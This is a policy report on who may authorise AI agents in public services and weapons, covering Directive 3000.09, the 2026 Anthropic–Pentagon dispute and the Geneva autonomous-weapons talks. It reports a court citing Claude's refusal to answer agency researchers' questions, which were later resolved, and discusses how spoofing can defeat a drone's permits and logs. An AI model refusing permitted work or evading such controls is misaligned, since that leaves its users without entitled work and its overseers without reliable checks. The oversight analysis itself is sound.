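America.gov answers questions in plain language using Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok. The administration planned to add transactions such as passport renewal and Medicare enrolment later in 2026, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*. A wrong answer about opening hours is easy to correct, but a missed enrolment deadline may leave someone without health cover for months. The portal could reduce that risk by showing people what it is about to submit and letting them withdraw the submission within a few days.

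Some emergency call centres also use AI agents. Aurelian, a US company, sells them a voice agent that takes non-emergency calls, such as noise complaints, and transfers the caller to a person if the matter is urgent. This frees call-takers for emergencies. The main risk is that the agent fails to transfer a caller who plays down chest pain or cannot speak freely because an attacker is in the room. A centre could estimate how often this happens by having staff listen to a random sample of the calls the agent did not transfer.

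Power companies have long used conventional automation that acts faster than either of these agents. In fire-prone parts of California, Pacific Gas and Electric sets protective devices to cut a line's power within a tenth of a second if a branch touches it, which is too fast for a person to approve. Restoring power can take hours because crews first inspect the line, and that may be too long for a customer on a breathing machine. If a utility lets an AI agent make such cuts, it will need to know where these customers live before the agent acts.

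An opinion article in RealClearDefense notes that the law has not settled who may authorise an agent in a public service, or what should happen when the agent's solution needs permission nobody has given. On America.gov, a citizen can authorise a passport application, but only the State Department can decide whether to issue the passport.

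## Who may authorise the machine: Directive 3000.09 and the Anthropic dispute

The Pentagon has had a written rule on autonomous weapons since 2012. The current version, the Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires senior officials to approve some of these weapons before anyone develops or fields them. It does not cover most of the software for drawing up target lists and battle plans or defending networks that spread through the US military in 2026. That year President Trump ordered an update to the directive, and the AI company Anthropic tried to set its own limits through its contract with the Pentagon.

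### What the directive requires

The directive separates autonomous weapons, which choose their own targets once activated, from semi-autonomous ones, which engage only individual targets or specific groups of targets that an operator has chosen. A particular formation of enemy tanks counts as a specific group, but a particular model of tank does not. An operator who sends a drone after five tanks on a road is therefore using a semi-autonomous weapon, even if the drone steers itself. If the operator tells the same drone to attack any tank of a given model in the valley, it is an autonomous weapon.

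Missiles that find their target after launch can also count as semi-autonomous if crews follow procedures that maximise the likelihood that the seeker will detect only the chosen target. If Hawley is right about the F/A-18 in 2003, crews can badly misjudge that likelihood, because the Patriot's seeker found an aircraft where the crew expected a ballistic missile.

Designers of both kinds of weapon must leave the people who command and use them "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate levels", even in its glossary, and does not require a human in the loop. A commander may exercise the judgement beforehand, by deciding where and when to switch the weapon on. This flexibility makes sense, because a crew facing a missile cannot review as much as a staff planning a raid. But an official who thinks a weapon leaves people too little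 control has no defined minimum to cite against it.

Other requirements are easier to test. A weapon must complete its attack within the time and area that the commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or get further input from an operator before continuing. Its controls must make clear which actions the operator performs and which the system will perform. The operators who shot down the F/A-18 readied their launchers without realising that the system would then fire, and a display that made this clear might have saved the aircraft.

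Unless an exception applies, autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews. The third official is the under secretary for research in the first review and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. Among other things, they check that the design accounts for risks to people and objects that are not targets, and that lawyers have reviewed the weapon. Before fielding, they also check that someone will monitor changes in the weapon's surroundings and data.

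A substantial change to the algorithms, targets or operating environment requires a new review. This is a good rule for a missile that gets new software every few years. But if developers update a weapon's AI every month, officials have to decide each time whether the change is substantial, and small changes may add up to a large one without any of them triggering a review.

It is hard to tell how often the process has stopped a weapon. Human Rights Watch (2023) cited a 2019 finding, prepared for Congress, that no weapon was then known to have gone through senior review. Contractors may have avoided designs that would need review, which would be a partial success for the process, or their weapons may have fallen within the exceptions.

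### Exceptions, waivers and lost links

The best-known exception covers defence against attacks that are too fast or too numerous for people to handle individually. An operator must supervise the weapon, its intended targets must be equipment, not people, and it must protect a staffed base or a crewed vehicle or ship. Patriot and Aegis would normally qualify. The exception removes only the senior review, so testing and the rule on human judgement still apply.

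Under Directive 3000.09, who may authorise a weapon depends on how the Pentagon intends to use it, regardless of how many friendly aircraft are nearby, although in 2003 that number mattered more than anything in Patriot's specification.

A second exception lets supervised weapons defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles in the same way. The case for skipping review is weaker there, because a delay would mean the loss of a vehicle with no crew aboard. The directive also exempts weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, and semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode.

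The deputy secretary can waive the senior review in cases of urgent military need. The waiver clause does not cover the rule on human judgement and sets no expiry date. The defence authorisation act for fiscal 2026 requires the Pentagon to notify Congress of these waivers, which gives legislators a chance to object but no veto. A weapon that falls within an exception needs no waiver, so the notice requirement does not apply to it.

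The 2023 version has no separate clause to replace the 2012 ban on choosing new targets after a lost link, but its definitions have much of the same effect. A drone designed to start choosing targets when its radio fails has an autonomous mode, so it needs senior review unless an exception applies. If it cannot stay within its time and area limits and cannot reach an operator, it must stop.

Neither version requires a drone that has already locked on to an approved target to break off its attack when the link drops. American troops using the same drones would face the Ukrainian pilots' problem of a civilian walking into the scene during the last 20 seconds.

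### What falls outside it

The directive applies only to weapon systems, which probably leaves out the Maven Smart System and the Agent Network. It also excludes all autonomous capabilities in cyberspace, so it does not cover the Army's network-defence agents or ECHOTRIBBLE, although ECHOTRIBBLE's purpose is to "neutralize" targets.

Whether the directive covers a piece of software depends partly on where it is installed. A semi-autonomous weapon may use autonomy to identify possible targets, rank them and bring them to an operator's attention. The directive covers a ranking tool built into a launcher but probably not the same tool on a headquarters computer, even though the headquarters tool could affect many more strikes.

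It is also unclear who has selected a target when an agent reduces 1,000 possibilities to three and an officer clicks on one. The directive defines target selection as identifying a target for engagement, and the agent has done most of that. The officer formally retains control, even if the check took 20 seconds. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating the definitions because people cannot agree on what an autonomous weapon is. For decision-support systems, a better definition may not be enough, because the rule would also have to specify what the officer must see and how much time the officer must have to review it.

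Until then, these tools depend mostly on the Pentagon's tenets for responsible AI, which GAO found that several projects were not fully following.

### What changed in 2026

In a January memo setting out his AI strategy, Hegseth said the department would become "an 'AI-first' warfighting force", KJZZ reported. He also told officials to put "any lawful use" terms into contracts for AI services, and those terms became the central issue in the dispute with Anthropic.

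In April the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine without announcing the change. Bloomberg obtained the text, which is unclassified but not public. According to NDTV's version of the Bloomberg report, *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a new chapter describes an expected move from people initiating actions to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and says the speed of future warfare may require "completely autonomous systems". The chapter also warns of serious moral and legal dilemmas and calls for unambiguous ethical guidelines, but does not supply them. The Pentagon replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. The chapter and the reply can both be true, because the chapter describes the future and the reply describes current practice.

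On 5 June, Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026). Mondaq's *National Security Memorandum Aims To Accelerate Deployment Of AI* explains that it requires the Pentagon to update Directive 3000.09 within 90 days and review it every year. AP's *Trump calls for military to accelerate use of AI while protecting Americans* (2026) reports that the order also calls for "deliberate adoption" of AI that respects the chain of command. The deadline for the update was 3 September, but by early December the Pentagon had apparently not published a new version, so the 2023 text is the latest public one.

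Meanwhile, Hegseth announced on 30 September that the Pentagon would set up an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring the military's scattered drone programmes together. A memo of 30 November set 1 October 2027 as the target for it to begin operating, and said that if Congress did not pass the necessary legislation, the secretary "can delegate available authorities as necessary" (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A single command could make it easier to say who is responsible for a weapon's limits, but the memo's mission statement is about building unmanned forces quickly and cheaply, and does not mention human judgement.

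### A supplier's conditions

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). The company wanted the contract to prohibit using its model Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes.

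Anthropic argued that current models were not reliable enough for weapons that act without human control, and that the law had not caught up with the surveillance that AI makes possible. The Pentagon argued that a supplier should not decide which lawful operations the military may carry out. It also feared that people might die if the model refused requests during an operation.

When negotiations failed, Hegseth announced that he would name Anthropic a supply-chain risk, a label meant to protect against sabotage by foreign adversaries. Trump also tried to stop all federal agencies from using Claude. The formal decision of 3 March relied on two laws, and Anthropic challenged each in a different court.

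Anthropic won the first case in August, when a federal court in California found the designation under one law invalid and an unconstitutional retaliation for the company's public statements, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) explains. It lost the second on 25 September, when an appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one.

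The two rulings do not directly contradict each other. Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War's Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the first law requires a bad motive, and neither court found that Anthropic had one. The Washington majority held that the second law requires no such motive, so the Pentagon's reasonable concern was enough. The dissenting judge thought both laws required malicious intent.

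The majority cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use. It also noted that the company trains the model and could in theory send updates. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer point out that Anthropic later resolved the refusals, and that the government dropped its claim that the company could manipulate the deployed government version. The evidence satisfied a court that deferred to the Pentagon on national security, but it does not show that Claude ever failed during an operation.

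Seventeen former national security officials, including Avril Haines and Susan Rice, asked the full court to reconsider. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* reports their argument that the Pentagon had made its decision before finding reasons for it, since Hegseth announced the designation four days before formally making it. They also feared that the ruling would discourage other companies from building in safeguards. On 18 November, the government opposed a rehearing, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). The full court had apparently not answered by early December. Contractors who used Claude in Pentagon work still risked breaking their contracts.

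Anthropic's conditions had one clear strength as a form of oversight, because neither side can change a contract alone. The Pentagon wrote Directive 3000.09 and can rewrite it, so "all lawful uses" sets no lasting limit on autonomous weapons. Anthropic also knows a good deal about where its model fails.

But voters did not choose Anthropic, and it can offer different terms in its next contract. The company may also know little about what happens on a classified network. If a competitor accepts the terms that Anthropic refused, the Pentagon switches suppliers and carries on. NSPM-11 makes it harder for companies to impose their own terms, because it calls for contract clauses that stop any company from disabling or degrading an AI system, and directs agencies to end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies.

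The conditions would also not have covered most of the cases described so far. A person approved each strike planned with Maven, so a ban on fully autonomous weapons would not have stopped the attack on the Minab school. Congress could write a limit into law, which would be as permanent as the contract's but would not depend on one company. For weapons, the law would need to specify how much review a person must carry out, because requiring only someone's approval would change very little.

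### Who answers when several people contributed

An error in an AI-assisted strike can involve at least four people or organisations, and each has a plausible reason to blame another.

| Who | What they control | Why they may avoid blame |
|---|---|---|
| Commander | The number of targets, the pace and which optional checks to keep | Did not know that the data or software was wrong |
| Operator | The final approval, if there is one | Followed procedure and had little time |
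| Developer | What the software selects, ranks and displays | Left the decision to the user under the contract |
| Data owner | Whether records are correct and current | Did not know that anyone would use the record for a strike |

Opponents of autonomous weapons often warn that nobody would be responsible for what the weapons do. The usual reply is that command responsibility already covers this. Under international criminal law, commanders are liable for crimes by their subordinates that they knew or had reason to know about and did not take reasonable steps to prevent or punish. Under Directive 3000.09, Pentagon personnel also remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI, and anyone who authorises or operates autonomous weapons must take appropriate care.

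This reply works well when a commander ignores a known danger. Someone who switches on a weapon after testers have warned that it cannot recognise ambulances has made a human decision, and the weapon's autonomy does not excuse it. Commanders can also be guilty because of their own orders, even if no subordinate commits a crime.

Command responsibility works less well when everyone made an honest mistake, because it requires a crime by a subordinate. An operator who reasonably believed that a school was a barracks has probably not committed a crime, and a machine cannot commit one. Suppose the commander, operator, developer and data owner each do their part correctly 99% of the time, and any single lapse leads to a wrong strike. About 39 of every 1,000 strikes would then be wrong (1 − 0.99⁴ ≈ 3.9%), although each of the four could have an excellent record.

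Victims may also find it difficult to sue. Relatives of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a US appeals court dismissed the case because American law bars claims that arise from combat. The state still has duties under international law for what its forces do, even if no individual is guilty, but a foreign family usually has no court in which to enforce them.

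The state is always responsible and a commander often will be, so it is wrong to say that no one is. But the law may find no individual guilty, while any discipline falls on whoever was nearest to the final decision. The military also investigates itself and can delay publishing the result for months, as it did with the Minab inquiry.

The Pentagon could reduce this problem by naming the people responsible before it uses a system. One person would be responsible for the target data, another for the software's settings and a third for the decision to skip an optional check. Hegseth already uses this idea to reduce delay. His September order on counter-drone weapons, described in ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*, assigns each approval hurdle an owner and a deadline, and requires a signed explanation for each rejected request. In it, he tells commanders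 to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon, and asks lawyers to finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the information they need. If approvals need less careful explanation than rejections, officials have a reason to approve doubtful requests.

### Keeping authority at machine speed

The named owner of a fast system may not have time to approve each action. The main proposals for keeping such systems under human authority are to authorise actions in advance, to prevent the machine from acting without authorisation, and to record enough for a later inquiry. These can be combined, but each has a different weakness when communication links fail.

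A commander could pre-authorise attacks by signing a digital permit that states what the machine may attack, where, until when and how many times. The machine would check the signature and the limits before each attack, which it can do without a radio. The directive's rule on time and area is already a step towards such a permit.

The weakness is that nobody can cancel the permit while the link is down. A short permit limits this danger but leaves the machine idle more often. Suppose, for illustration, that a commander signs a permit just before the link fails. The link takes an average of 4 hours to return, and an event that should cancel the permit happens on average once every 20 hours, with both times varying at random. A two-hour permit then has about a 10% chance of needing cancellation before it expires and a 61% chance of expiring before the link returns. For a ten-hour permit, the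 chances are 39% and 8%. A commander could reasonably choose the short permit near a town and the long one over open sea.

Satellite navigation spoofing is a worse problem, because it can make the machine apply a geographic limit in the wrong place. If false signals shift a drone's calculated position by 5 km, the area in which it can attack also shifts by 5 km, and it may attack a village outside the authorised area. Its records would then show that it had stayed inside. A cap on the number of attacks is harder to defeat this way, since the drone can count its own attacks without outside information.

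Under a default of no action, a machine must not attack if it has no valid permit or cannot check the one it has. This is sensible for a drone approaching a building that can be attacked later, but it lets the enemy disarm the machine by jamming its link for long enough. For Patriot, inaction may mean that a missile kills the people whom the battery protects. A commander could set the opposite default for such a weapon, but only against very fast objects on a ballistic path. The false track of 2003 would have passed that test, so even this narrow rule needs independent confirmation, such as from a second sensor.

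People may take more care if they know an investigator will read the log, but a log cannot stop an attack. It should include the permit, the data the machine used, the options it rejected and what the operator saw. A weapon that explodes on its target destroys any log stored on board, and it cannot send a copy without a link. A machine that sets its clock by satellite navigation may record the wrong times if someone spoofs the signal. Headquarters can still keep the permit and everything it received before the link failed. These records are often enough to judge the person who authorised the attack, but not to find out what the machine did in its last minute.

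The three work best together. The permit records what a person allowed, the default stops the machine when the permit expires, and the log lets someone check both. They suit a weapon better than a planning agent, because "no more than two attacks inside this square" is easier to write as a rule than "do not leave out anything important".

### The Geneva talks

Governments have discussed international rules on autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty that restricts weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. Its review conference meets only once every five years, most recently in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) describes a report by government experts that gave delegates "elements for an instrument" to work from. The experts had agreed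 on the elements without deciding whether they should be legally binding. Human Rights Watch urged governments to spend a year turning the report into a binding protocol.

At the conference, at least 50 countries, including France, Germany and Brazil, wanted a strict timetable for binding rules, while the United States proposed spending five years on non-binding guidelines (WGCU, 2026, *U.N. talks seek to rein in 'killer robots'*). Russia and Israel also opposed binding rules. InfoCom, a Greek news site, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules soon.

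Supporters argue that a machine cannot apply the laws of war. Georgia Haines, a legal adviser at the Red Cross, told WGCU that such weapons may not recognise that a soldier is wounded or trying to surrender. A drone pilot with a blurred picture may miss this too, but can hesitate and look again. Opponents can correctly answer that the laws of war already apply to autonomous weapons, but that does not settle how a commander should apply them to a weapon when, as News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate 'killer robots'?* (2026) points out, its operator may not know precisely what it will strike, or when and where.

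The talks ended after 4 a.m. on Saturday 21 November with an agreement to continue for another two years. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 member states could not agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding instrument. According to InfoCom, Russian objections weakened the result, but the Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called it an important achievement. A diplomat from a country that wants new law found it disappointing but thought it could have been much worse.

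The convention works by consensus, so one country can block a treaty. Some observers want willing states to negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the ban on anti-personnel landmines. The United States never joined that ban, but WGCU notes that it gradually stopped deploying landmines and reduced its stockpiles, so a treaty may influence countries that reject it. Armies may be less willing to give up autonomous weapons if they think enemy jamming makes such weapons necessary.

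A treaty along these lines would also leave out much of the software in use. The negotiators are concerned with weapons that select and engage targets by themselves, so a system like Lavender or Maven would probably not be covered as long as a person approved each strike. The talks now have until late 2028, about a year after the Pentagon's Autonomous Warfare Command is due to begin operating.
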